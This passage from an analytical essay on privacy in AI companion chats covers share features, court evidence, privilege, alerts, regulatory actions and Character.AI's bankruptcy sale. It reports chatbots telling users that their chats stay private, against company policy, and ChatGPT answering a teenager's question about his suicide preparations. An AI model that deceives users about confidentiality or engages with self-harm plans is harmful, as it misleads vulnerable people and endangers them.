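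In contextual integrity terms, these users had chosen a recipient, usually a particular friend or their own email account, and the design substituted a different one. Grok gave its users no warning. ChatGPT had far more users than Grok, yet search engines listed about 80 times as many Grok chats. Nobody knows how many links people created on each service, but the gap suggests that leaving the box unticked by default protected most ChatGPT users.

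Some Meta AI users seemed to think that "Share" saved a chat privately, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025). They posted confessions, medical details and legal problems. Because people log in with an Instagram or Facebook account, a reporter for 404 Media could easily connect almost all of these chats to real people. The Mozilla Foundation blamed the lack of familiar icons and clear signs that a chat was about to become public. According to CPO Magazine, Meta then added a pop-up warning users that what they post may become public. The Mozilla Foundation complained that a mandatory warning screen had appeared only briefly.

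Tapping a button to share a chat is good evidence of consent only if the user understood who would receive it. The people who posted medical details to Meta's feed under their own names evidently didn't. Meta could reply that no chat appeared in the feed until its user tapped the button, and that by August 2025 the button's label said anyone would be able to see the conversation. But removing the option, as OpenAI did, takes little away from users, because anyone who wants to publish a chat can still copy it.

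### Chats as evidence

The Washington Post found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court*. The number of investigations that use them is unknown, because neither police nor the parties to a lawsuit have to present everything they obtain. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) opens with a teenage boy who asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The court filings quote the boy's message, including his father's words.

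In criminal cases, chats can show a suspect's intentions. KION reports that prosecutors in a double murder case cited questions the defendant allegedly asked ChatGPT, and that a conversation with Snapchat's AI was key evidence in a 2024 murder trial in Virginia. These cases mainly involve general assistants, though Snapchat's chatbot is closer to a companion.

Police can sometimes get companion chats by searching a suspect's phone, without the platform's help. In *Ex Machina*, Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026) tested what investigators could recover from six companion apps on a simulated Android phone. Replika, Linky, Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI stored conversations on the phone in readable form, and Replika also kept a list of facts about the user. Character.AI and Kindroid kept conversations on their servers, but the researchers found login credentials on the phone and used them to download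 the chats.

Deleting chats often failed to erase them. After the researchers deleted a Replika account, its conversations remained in files meant for crash reports. When asked to clear a conversation, Linky started a new one and kept the old one. Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI left deleted messages in a file where the database logs its changes. The researchers couldn't retrieve deleted chats from Kindroid or Character.AI, although they couldn't check Character.AI's backups. They had full control of the simulated phone; a locked phone would be harder to search, and iPhone versions of the apps may store data differently.

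Civil cases also allow discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records. In a divorce, the wife of the married man in the earlier examples might obtain his confession this way.

### Does any privilege cover a chat with an AI?

A privilege is a rule that keeps certain conversations out of court, such as those between a client and a lawyer. US federal courts have recognised one for psychotherapy since the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, but no general privilege protects what people tell a chatbot.

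The leading decision concerns Bradley Heppner, a fraud defendant who used Claude to prepare for meetings with his lawyers. FBI agents found 31 of the resulting documents on devices seized from a Dallas mansion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026). In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that the documents were not protected from the government by attorney-client privilege or by work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege requires that a communication be between client and lawyer, be confidential, and be made for the purpose of legal advice. As Day on Torts' *No Privilege for AI* explains, the documents failed at least two of these tests and probably all three, and Heppner's lawyers conceded that they hadn't told him to use Claude.

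Other courts may be more protective. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* contrasts the decision with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected work product prepared with AI. The law firm Saiber, in *Federal Court Rules Client's AI-Generated Documents Not Privileged* (2026), objects to the reasoning that a chat isn't confidential if the platform's privacy policy disclaims confidentiality. By that logic, a client who uses a free Gmail account might lose privilege over a lawyer's emails. Saiber argues that courts should consider what people reasonably expect in practice, and that people reasonably expect AI chats to be private.

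Contextual integrity supports Saiber's point about privacy policies, but it doesn't imply that companion chats should be privileged. Courts can usually make a friend testify about a confession, and police with a warrant can seize a diary. Of the older relationships that companions resemble, only therapy and marriage come with a privilege. The best argument for extending the therapist's privilege is that people now tell companions what they might otherwise tell a therapist, and will stop if they fear that a court could read it. A chat log is also much more revealing than a friend's testimony, because it is complete and word for word. Even without a privilege, then, courts should allow access only to the relevant messages and remove details about other people, such as the teenager's father.

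Some orders reach users who have nothing to do with the case. In May 2025, a court hearing a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted. The Nation (2025) discussed the order as a threat to people who use ChatGPT for mental health support. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September, but the court later told OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Handing over these chats is much harder to justify than a warrant for a suspect's phone, because someone's account of a failing marriage does nothing to show whether ChatGPT copies news articles, and the couple may still be identifiable without their names.

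Platforms can also want secrecy for their own reasons. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI had banned an account linked to the shooter for violent content in June 2025, but that a second account stayed active. Victims, their families and the provincial government sued the company in California. OpenAI asked the court to keep the shooter's chats sealed, citing the police investigation and a US law that restricts providers from disclosing their users' communications.

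Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons to keep the logs secret. Advice on weapons and some identifying details will stay sealed. Publishing the chats goes well beyond giving them to the plaintiffs' lawyers, but the public has a strong interest in knowing how the chatbot responded to a future killer. Sealing the record would mainly have protected the company. If lawmakers create a privilege for AI chats, they should therefore give it to the user, as the therapist's privilege belongs to the patient, so that a platform can't use it to hide its product's replies.

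### Telling parents, emergency contacts or police

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits also raise the question of when a platform should report a user without a court order. OpenAI decided in 2025 that the banned account didn't meet its threshold for contacting the police. That August, it said human reviewers examined chats its software had flagged for threats to others, and might refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. After the shooting, it told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would now report such an account.

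Parents get more limited information. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting them link their account to a teenager's. They can't read the chats, but the company may alert them if its reviewers see signs of acute distress. OpenAI had also said it was exploring ways for teenagers to name an emergency contact. In March 2025, Character.AI introduced weekly reports for parents, which listed the time a child spent on the service and the characters the child talked to most. The reports left out the messages, but a parent could still infer from a character's name that a child is gay.

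People often compare these alerts with a therapist's duty to warn, which comes from a California case. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could identify her as Tatiana Tarasoff and told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the victim. Many other states adopted some version of the rule, though some permit a warning without requiring it.

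A therapist is in a much better position to apply this rule than a platform. The therapist has met the patient, can ask further questions and can arrange treatment instead of calling the police. A reviewer at a platform sees text from a stranger, who may be writing fiction and whose address the reviewer may not know. A therapist can also lose their licence for breaking a confidence without good reason, a risk that reviewers don't face because they don't need a licence.

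But a platform may know about a danger when no one else does, and its product takes part in the conversation. On the day 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide, he sent ChatGPT a photograph of his preparations. The chatbot answered his question about them and told him that they could talk about whatever was behind it with "No judgment", according to court documents that PolitiFact describes. A friend who saw that photograph would have called somebody. A confidentiality norm that requires a company to stay silent when it knows of such a message is hard to defend.

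The main argument against alerts is that they could lead to deaths by discouraging people from confiding in a chatbot. The person in the Elon survey who hides suicidal thoughts from a therapist, but not from a chatbot, may tell no one if the chatbot can also alert someone. Justice William Clark made this argument in his *Tarasoff* dissent, predicting that a duty to warn would deter people from treatment and lead to more violence. The economist Griffin Edwards found some support for this prediction, estimating in 2014 that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides by about 5%. He compared states that may differ in other ways, so his estimate is a reason for caution about alerts but is not conclusive.

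The other serious objection is that most flags will be false alarms, as they are in suicide detection. A mistaken alert could also reveal a teenager's sexuality to hostile parents.

Surveys give little guidance on what users would accept. In the experiment by Tran and colleagues, even the purpose of fighting terrorism didn't make sharing chats detectably more acceptable. But the vignettes described handing conversations to an organisation in bulk. People might object to that and still want someone to act on a specific threat.

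The case for an alert depends on who receives it. An adult who has named an emergency contact in advance has agreed to the disclosure, so a platform can alert that contact at a fairly low threshold. Parents of younger children have a strong claim to know if their child is at risk of suicide, unless the chats suggest that the parents are the danger. Alerting the police should require the most evidence, namely a specific and imminent threat that a trained person has reviewed. The companion should ask the user what is going on before any alert is sent, unless an emergency leaves no time. The platform should explain its rules before users confide in the companion.

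An alert should also contain no more than the recipient needs in order to help. If the married man writes that he can't go on, and he has named his wife as his emergency contact, the platform can tell her that he may be in danger and should not be alone, but it should leave out what he confessed.

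## Regulators' cases and companion laws

Most legal action against companion platforms has been about children, suicide and deceptive marketing. Few rules deal with what a platform may remember, infer or pass on, and most of those only require the company to tell users what it does, without changing how the information flows. A handful of laws go further and forbid sharing information with particular recipients or using it in particular ways.

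### Replika and the Italian data protection authority

On 2 February 2023, after press reports about Replika, Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) ordered the app's US maker, Luka, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Luka blocked the app there. In June, the Garante suspended the order on six conditions, including an updated privacy policy, an age check at registration and a simple way for users to see, correct or delete their data.

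In its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante found that Replika was breaking the GDPR in three ways on the day of the first order.

Luka had not identified its legal bases, the grounds on which the GDPR lets a company use personal data. There are six, including consent and the performance of a contract, and the company must choose one for each use and tell people which. Replika's policy said only that Luka processed data when the service required it, when the user had consented or when the law otherwise authorised it. The married man could not have learned from this whether Luka needed his permission to train its language model on his confession. Luka later explained that it relied on its contract with users for the conversations and on "legitimate interest" for training. That ground allows a company to use data without consent unless the user's interests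 outweigh its own. But the assessment Luka submitted had no date and didn't weigh those interests.

The policy was also available only in English, gave no retention period, and didn't distinguish data used for chatting from data used to improve the model. It led users to believe that automated systems made important decisions about them, though Luka denied that they did.

The third problem was age. Luka said Replika was for adults, but the company asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it didn't block those who said they were children. The Garante treated this partly as a breach of data minimisation, because a service for adults doesn't need children's data.

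By April 2025, Luka had matched each use of data to a legal basis, but the policy was still only in English and still gave no retention period. Someone who failed the new age check could easily get around it by opening a private browser window and trying again with a different email address. The Garante announced that May that it had fined Luka €5 million and given it 30 days to fix the remaining problems. Luka appealed. The Garante also opened a second inquiry, into the training of Replika's model, and asked what personal data Luka uses and whether it anonymises the data.

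The appeal could succeed without a court deciding whether Luka misused anyone's data. PPC Land reports that in March 2026 a Rome court annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI, almost entirely on a procedural point. Luka also raised a procedural question by claiming to have staff in the Netherlands, which could have put the Dutch authority in charge of the case. The Garante found no evidence of a Dutch office.

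In terms of contextual integrity, the decision restricts who may be a sender by keeping children from confiding in Replika. It also regulates what the company must tell everyone else. The Garante left the question of whether Luka may train a model on intimate chats to the second inquiry.

The Garante also did not rule on Luka's argument that people who mention sensitive matters in a chat do so spontaneously and thereby give explicit consent. The order of February 2023 had cited Article 9 of the GDPR, which protects sensitive data, but the final charges left it out. Confiding in the companion is not permission for the company to use the message for anything else, yet under Luka's argument the married man would consent to the company's processing of his confession simply by typing it.

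The case also shows that enforcement can have drawbacks for users. Blocking Replika protected Italian users' data but also cut them off from their companions. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) recalls that users grieved when Replika restricted its romantic features that month under regulatory pressure. The Garante also wants Luka to ask users to confirm their age again when their messages clearly suggest that they are under 18. Like other ways of estimating age from behaviour, this would mean analysing adults' conversations too.

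### What the Federal Trade Commission asked

The United States has no general federal privacy law that covers companion chats. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive people or treat them unfairly. It also enforces a children's privacy rule, which applies only to data about children under 13. *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety* (Truță, 2025) notes that the amended rule requires parents' opt-in consent for targeted advertising and sets tighter limits on keeping and sharing data.

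In 2025, the FTC announced that it had ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The announcement is mostly about children, but the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* covers nearly every information flow that a companion chat can set off.

| Flow | What the companies had to describe |
|---|---|
| Saved memory | How the product uses memories and chat history when it answers |
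| Inference | Every type of summary or inference the company draws from chats, and any profiles it assigns to users because of what they write |
| Model provider | The part any outside company plays in generating replies, with the contract |
| Staff access | Who can see the data, for what purpose, and how the company checks |
| Advertisers and buyers | Who receives or buys the data, and how the company makes money from it |
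| Deletion | What users can delete, and how long the company keeps data after a deletion request |
| Assurances | What the company tells users about its handling of data, including through the chatbot itself |

The order defines personal information to include both sides of a conversation, health data, sexual orientation and anything the company infers from these. A note that the married man is "probably gay" is therefore personal information, even though he never said he was. The question about assurances covers what chatbots say as well as what companies publish, so the FTC could be as interested in a companion's promise to keep a secret as in the company's privacy policy.

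The FTC also avoided becoming another recipient of the chats. It ordered any company that federal law treats as a provider of communications services not to hand over the contents of customers' communications beyond what the order's questions request.

One weakness is the choice of companies. All except Character.AI's maker are large technology firms whose chatbots serve many purposes. The list leaves out Luka and the makers of Nomi and Talkie, although the audits of companion apps found trackers at Luka and Talkie that their privacy policies don't name.

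The orders are part of a 6(b) study, named after the section of the law that authorises it, and they also don't forbid anything. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, explains that a company must answer or challenge the order, but that the FTC doesn't use the answers for law enforcement. The usual result is a staff report, which may influence later cases. The FTC will report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymously, so readers may learn that some companies sell inferences, but not which ones.

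As of June 2026, the FTC had not yet released the report from its study of the chatbot industry. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the report could give lawmakers evidence in a debate driven by anecdotes (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). The study will also inform the agency's enforcement strategy. The subpoenas described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* are part of a separate investigation.

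### Complaints and state lawsuits

In January 2025, before the FTC began its study, the campaign groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a 67-page complaint with it against Luka. As Mills summarises it, they accused the company of deceptive marketing, fake testimonials and pressure to buy upgrades that exploited users' vulnerabilities. These allegations concern how Replika attracts people and keeps them talking, not where the chats go afterwards, but they still matter for privacy because a confession is less clearly voluntary if the company obtained it by manipulating a lonely person.

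A second complaint came in June 2025 from a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America, which objected to "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The coalition said the characters assured users of confidentiality although the companies' terms contradicted this. In August, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation of the same two companies. He similarly said that chatbots often claim confidentiality although the companies log the chats and use them for advertising and development.

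Campaigners and officials both rely on the law of deception, which suits broken promises of secrecy because they don't have to prove that advertising is, in general, an improper use of a confession. But deception law would permit the same information flow if a company made no promises, or trained its characters to say that nothing is private.

In 2023, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online therapy company, had promised to keep health information private and then shared it with Facebook and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million and accepted an order that forbids it to share health data for advertising. Although the case was about deception, the order limits who may receive the data and for what use, whatever BetterHelp promises in future. The FTC could seek similar terms from a companion platform.

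Kentucky has gone further than these complaints by making a data protection claim in court. It sued Character.AI's maker on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first chatbot harm suit by a state. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* says the state accuses the company of unfairly collecting and exploiting children's data. The suit relies partly on the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act, which had taken effect about a week earlier.

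The complaint also describes a technology that "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions", according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. This objection is to how the company obtains information, and it would apply even if the company never shared any. Kentucky wants civil penalties and an order to stop the company from offering the product in its current form. Legal Reader puts the penalties at no less than $2,000 per violation.

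Character.AI replied that it was reviewing the allegations and had already gone beyond the law by stopping under-18s in the United States from having open-ended chats. But Mills notes that it enforces such limits partly through selfies, so the company now asks some users for more personal information in order to keep children from disclosing too much.

The data claim may be hard to win. Kentucky's act gives a company 30 days to correct a violation after written notice, so Character.AI could object that the state sued too soon. If the claim succeeds, it will mainly protect children, though the act also gives adults some rights. For example, a company needs consent to process data that indicates someone's sexual orientation or a mental health diagnosis, and users can opt out of the sale of their data. But only the attorney general can sue to enforce these rights.

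### What the companion statutes require

Since 2025, several states have passed laws on chatbots that act as companions or therapists. California's SB 243 and New York's companion law are the best known, but Utah's HB 452, on mental health chatbots, has much stronger rules on data.

| | California | New York | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which chatbots** | Those that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Those that simulate a relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters | Those that hold therapy-like conversations and appear to offer help with mental health |
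| **Saying it is an AI** | If a reasonable person could be misled | At the start, and every three hours in a long conversation | Before use, after a week's absence and whenever the user asks |
| **Self-harm** | A protocol, with referrals to crisis services | A protocol, with referrals to crisis services | No direct duty, though a written safety policy can help a company defend itself |
| **Known minors** | Reminders every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexual content | No special rules | No special rules |
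| **Selling or sharing chats** | No rule | No rule | Forbidden, with exceptions |
| **Choosing advertisements from chats** | No rule | No rule | Forbidden |

New York's law counts memory among the features that make a chatbot a companion, but it does not limit what a companion may remember, how long the platform may keep it or who else may see it. A platform could argue that a chatbot without memory falls outside the law, in which case its users would lose the protocol the law requires for suicidal messages.

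California's SB 243 lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and Mills argues that this exposes companies to litigation before any regulator acts. But users can't sue under the law over the sale of their chats, because it doesn't restrict such sales. Its one privacy protection covers the annual reports that platforms must send to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. These reports must state how often platforms referred users to crisis services, and may not contain personal information.

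The duty to identify the chatbot as an AI means users learn that no person is on the other side of the conversation, but it doesn't require any mention of the company that receives their messages. Many of the users in the interview studies confided in a chatbot because it wasn't human and couldn't gossip, so a reminder every three hours that they are talking to a machine might encourage them to continue confiding. It would be more useful to also tell them that the company keeps the conversation and who can read it.

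Connecticut's SB 5 is mainly about protecting minors, according to Mills. California's SB 300, which cleared a committee in August 2026, would require platforms to prevent sexually explicit material and manipulative techniques that keep people chatting. If the bill covers using a detected mood to prolong a conversation, it would restrict a particular use of an inference, which the earlier California law doesn't do.

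### Utah's limits on recipients and uses

Under Utah's law, the company behind a mental health chatbot may not sell or share what a user types, or health information that identifies the user, with three exceptions. The company may send health information to a health care provider that asks for it, if the user consents, and to the user's health plan, if the user requests this. It may also share with a contractor the information needed to make the chatbot work, but both companies must then follow the federal privacy rules that apply to hospitals and their suppliers.

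The ban follows the method of contextual integrity quite closely. The legislature compared the chatbot with a therapist, named the recipients that a therapist's patient would expect, and excluded the others. Users can't accidentally waive the ban by accepting the terms of service. The exception for contractors lets a small company use another firm's language model, so the ban doesn't stop the product from working.

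The advertising rule applies even when a person's messages never leave the company. A platform may not use them to decide whether to show an advertisement, what to advertise or how to present it, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. In effect, Utah has adopted the "use" parameter that Datta proposed adding to contextual integrity. Meta's practice of choosing advertisements based on chats would be illegal on a chatbot covered by this law, even though the chats stay inside Meta.

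The law's main weakness is that it applies only if the company presents the chatbot as able to help with mental health, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. Replika might qualify, because the Garante's decision describes it as a product that offers to reduce anxiety and teach coping skills, and that users can set up as a therapist. An app that sells only a virtual boyfriend probably wouldn't qualify, even if the married man told it exactly what he would tell a therapist. The norms that apply would then depend on the company's marketing, although the user needs the same confidentiality in both apps.

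Utah also doesn't limit how long a company can keep a memory, and its ban on sharing doesn't prevent the company from training its own model on the messages. The ban may not stop the company from selling some of its inferences either. For example, if it concludes that a user is gay, that conclusion isn't something the user typed, and it isn't obviously health information.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

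In the European Union, the AI Act adds to the GDPR. Since August 2026, it has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The requirement resembles the American disclosure rules and has the same limitation.

Two other rules in the Act mostly don't cover companions because they apply only to conclusions drawn from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. One requires companies that use emotion recognition to tell the people concerned, and the other bans systems that categorise people to deduce their sexual orientation. A companion that detects sadness in a user's voice could fall under the first rule. The rule would not cover one that detects sadness in typed messages, although text can be at least as revealing. Europeans who confide in a companion by text therefore have to rely on the GDPR and its protection of inferred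 sensitive traits.

The Act also bans AI that distorts people's behaviour by manipulating them or exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A platform that inferred a user was suicidally lonely and used this to keep them chatting all night might break this rule. It would usually be difficult to prove that a sentimental bedtime message was likely to cause significant harm.

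### Consent compared with fixed limits

Some of these laws rely on notice and consent. Others prohibit some recipients or uses even if the user clicks "I agree". The GDPR does both. It requires companies to collect data for stated purposes and not to reuse it in incompatible ways, but it lets users consent to many uses.

The best argument for consent is that companion users want different things. Some want to preserve every message from a partner they have lost, while others want the platform to delete its record of a bad evening by morning. Some would gladly accept advertisements in return for a free companion. A legislature can't set one rule without overriding somebody's choice, and adults ordinarily decide for themselves whom to trust with a secret.

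Fixed limits can also damage the product. A companion needs past conversations to seem like the same partner from day to day, and a law that forbade using a conversation for anything beyond the next reply would abolish saved memory. A ban on all training with conversations could make a companion worse at responding to someone in danger. Luka told the Garante that it takes small pieces of conversation, removes names and other identifiers, shuffles the pieces, and uses them to improve its model and its filters for harmful content.

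Regulation also burdens companies. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork of rules. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards to bans and age checks. The argument is about children, but it partly applies to data rules too. A platform that had to keep memories for 30 days in one state and delete them after seven in another might switch memory off or leave the smaller market.

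Consent is unusually weak when the user has a relationship with an AI companion. A shopper who dislikes a new privacy policy can go to another shop, but a companion user who refuses one may lose a partner of several years, and the company knows this. The companion can also influence the user's decision. The user's agreement is therefore almost no evidence that they approve of the policy.

The married man also cannot consent for his wife, who appears in his chats. Utah's ban covers his messages about both himself and her, without anyone having to ask her.

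Fixed limits on who may receive data also have the practical advantage that outsiders can check them. Researchers can watch an app's network traffic to see whether it sends a chat title to Google, but they can't tell from outside whether a user understood a notice. Limits on internal uses are harder to check because training and advertising decisions happen on the company's own servers. Enforcing them requires the power to demand documents, which the FTC used for its study.

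Consent and fixed limits suit different flows. Consent is appropriate for saved memory, because the user benefits from it directly and can change their mind, provided that the companion still works for those who refuse. Fixed limits are better for selling chats and for choosing advertisements from them. These uses contribute nothing to the conversation, and the interviews, surveys and older relationships all count against them. Users would lose little personalisation, since a companion can remember a man's marriage without telling an advertiser about it. Platforms would lose some revenue, but they could still sell subscriptions or show advertisements that don't depend on what users say. A ban on selling chats also creates less of a patchwork than different retention periods do, because a company can comply with it everywhere.

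Training falls in between. A law could allow platforms to use properly anonymised excerpts to improve safety filters, and require separate consent for other training. The difficulty is deciding what counts as proper anonymisation, and the Garante's second inquiry could provide the first detailed answer for companion platforms.

### Flows the rules still miss

The married man's case shows the limits of these laws. In New York, his companion must tell him every three hours that it isn't human. In Utah, the company can't sell his confession if the companion appears to offer help with his mental health. In Italy, the company must tell him its legal basis for using the confession and how long it will keep it. None of the three American statutes prevents the companion from mentioning the confession at the wrong moment, such as when his wife is looking at the screen. European rules on fairness and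 accuracy might help if the memory is false or out of date, but they weren't written for accurate memories mentioned tactlessly. Better design would probably help more than a statute, because a rule about tact would be very hard to enforce.

Inferences outside the protected categories are a more serious gap. A platform may conclude that a user is lonely, easily flattered or likely to pay after an argument. In most of the United States, no companion law limits how it uses these conclusions to sell upgrades or prolong conversations. The FTC could call an extreme case unfair, and its study covers both inferences and ways of increasing chat time, but it hasn't set a rule yet.

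The people whom users talk about have few practical protections. Replika's 2022 privacy policy had a section on people mentioned in chats, so Luka evidently knew that it held data about them. In Europe, a user's wife could in theory ask a platform for her data, but she would have to know that her husband used the app, and the company couldn't answer her fully without revealing what he had confided. A right of access can't resolve that conflict, but limiting who can receive the data protects both of them.

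Many small apps may also fall outside the general privacy laws. Kentucky's act usually applies only to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents, or of 25,000 if they earn more than half their revenue by selling data. A new companion app with a few thousand users in the state could hold their intimate secrets and still be exempt. The leaks at companion sites give little reason to supervise small companies less.

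A rule against selling data may not apply when someone buys the whole company. Kentucky's act doesn't count a transfer of records to a new owner through a merger, an acquisition or a bankruptcy as a sale of data. A company that users have never heard of could therefore end up owning all their chats, even if they had opted out of having them sold.

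## The sale of Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

A new company may soon hold Character.AI users' chats. Character Technologies, which runs the service, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. The company told users in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell, license or dispose of all or nearly all of its assets. Those assets include the app, the AI models and the conversations.

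Disney offered $20 million, but only for some legal claims and a licence to part of Character.AI's intellectual property. Someone else would have to buy the app, and Character.AI didn't name a bidder for it until mid-November.

On 14 October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any buyer would have to meet nine conditions. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) lists several of them. The buyer would have to check users' ages effectively and remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. It could not train models on chats beyond what users had consented to, and it would have to let users refuse targeted advertising once for the whole account instead of on each device.

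On 27 October, the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases, objected to the company's proposed sale procedures. It asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the court on which data the company could sell and on what terms. The states joined the objection two days later, adding that the company had not made it "readily apparent" that it wanted to sell its entire platform (Rijo, 2026, *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*).

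### When a bankrupt company may sell personal data

The US Bankruptcy Code has a special rule for companies that promised not to pass on their customers' personal information. It applies if the company's privacy policy, as it stood on the day of the bankruptcy filing, prohibited transfers to unaffiliated parties. Such a company may sell the information only if one of these conditions holds:

- The sale is consistent with the policy.
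- The court approves the sale after the appointment of an ombudsman and a hearing. The judge must consider the circumstances and conditions of the sale, and can't approve it if someone shows that it would break another law.

The ombudsman is an independent expert who reports to the judge on what the company promised in its policy, how much privacy customers could lose or gain, and which conditions would reduce the loss. The ombudsman may also advise on whether the sale would break other laws. The judge doesn't have to follow the advice. The bankrupt company's estate pays the ombudsman, so the cost falls on its creditors.

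Like contextual integrity, this rule starts from the terms on which people shared their information. But it takes those terms from the company's privacy policy, which few customers read, and only from the version in force on the day the bankruptcy case begins. A company that expects to go bankrupt can therefore weaken the rule's protection by rewriting its policy before it files.

*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a filing in which the US Trustee says Character.AI updated its policy on 1 July, when it was "actively seeking to sell its assets". The Trustee asked the company to produce the earlier versions, and to explain whether they had mentioned a sale and how it had told users about changes. The company's position is fairly strong if it had warned users for years that a buyer might receive their data, but if it added the warning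 in July, many users had already confided in its characters on different terms.

The company argues that its policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). If that is right, the sale is consistent with the policy and the Code doesn't require an ombudsman.

### What users heard about confidentiality

Anyone who asked a Character.AI chatbot about privacy could get a very different impression from someone who read the policy.

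| Source | Assurance or warning |
|---|---|
| A therapist character, in a test by two consumer groups | "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" |
| A chatbot quoted by the US Trustee | It would share nothing without the user's explicit permission |
| The privacy policy, as the California attorney general quotes it | "we do not sell personal information" |
| The privacy policy, as the US Trustee describes it | The company may disclose personal information in some cases, and may transfer it if someone buys the company |

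The therapist's promise comes from a January 2026 study of five Character.AI therapy bots by the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the states repeated it to the court. Other companies also give false assurances, and a few examples can't show how many Character.AI users received one. But the two chatbots made the same kind of promise to different people, and the company was responsible for what its product told users.

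The policy's two statements may be legally consistent, because some privacy laws, including Kentucky's, don't count handing data to whoever buys the company as selling it. But someone deciding whether to tell a chatbot about an eating disorder would probably read the first statement as a promise that no other company would get the chat in exchange for money.

If the married man had asked one of these characters to keep his secret, he could reasonably have concluded that it would not be shared unless he agreed. In contextual integrity terms, the chatbot would have presented his explicit consent as the transmission principle.

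### The contract of 16 November

On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the app. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of the company's liabilities. It would receive $350,000 if the company sold the app to someone else.

The two companies signed a contract on 16 November. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, it requires a court order with these features:

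- The order must approve the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".
- It must free the buyer from liability for users' interactions with Character.AI before the sale closes.
- It must not impose obligations on the buyer that the buyer hasn't accepted.

The chatbot quoted by the US Trustee told its user that nothing would leave the conversation without explicit permission, but the contract depends on nobody having to ask for that permission.

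The contract also contains statements by Character Technologies about users' consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with attorneys general. These statements lapse when the sale closes. A seller makes such statements to protect the buyer, not the customers, and in bankruptcy sales they often end at closing because the seller will soon have no money to compensate the buyer if they prove false. A more serious gap is that the buyer makes no commitment about how it will treat users' privacy or safety after it takes over.

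The states had already asked for such commitments. The company's draft contract of 5 November contained none of their nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

The company also tried to keep the buyer's financial backer secret. It told the court that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy and harm its ability to compete (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). This may be an ordinary commercial concern, but nobody can judge an information flow without knowing the recipient. A fund that wants to run a chatbot business would use the archive very differently from one that owns a data broker.

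Judge Brendan Shannon let Smirks and Pangs open the bidding on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

### The ombudsman and the auction

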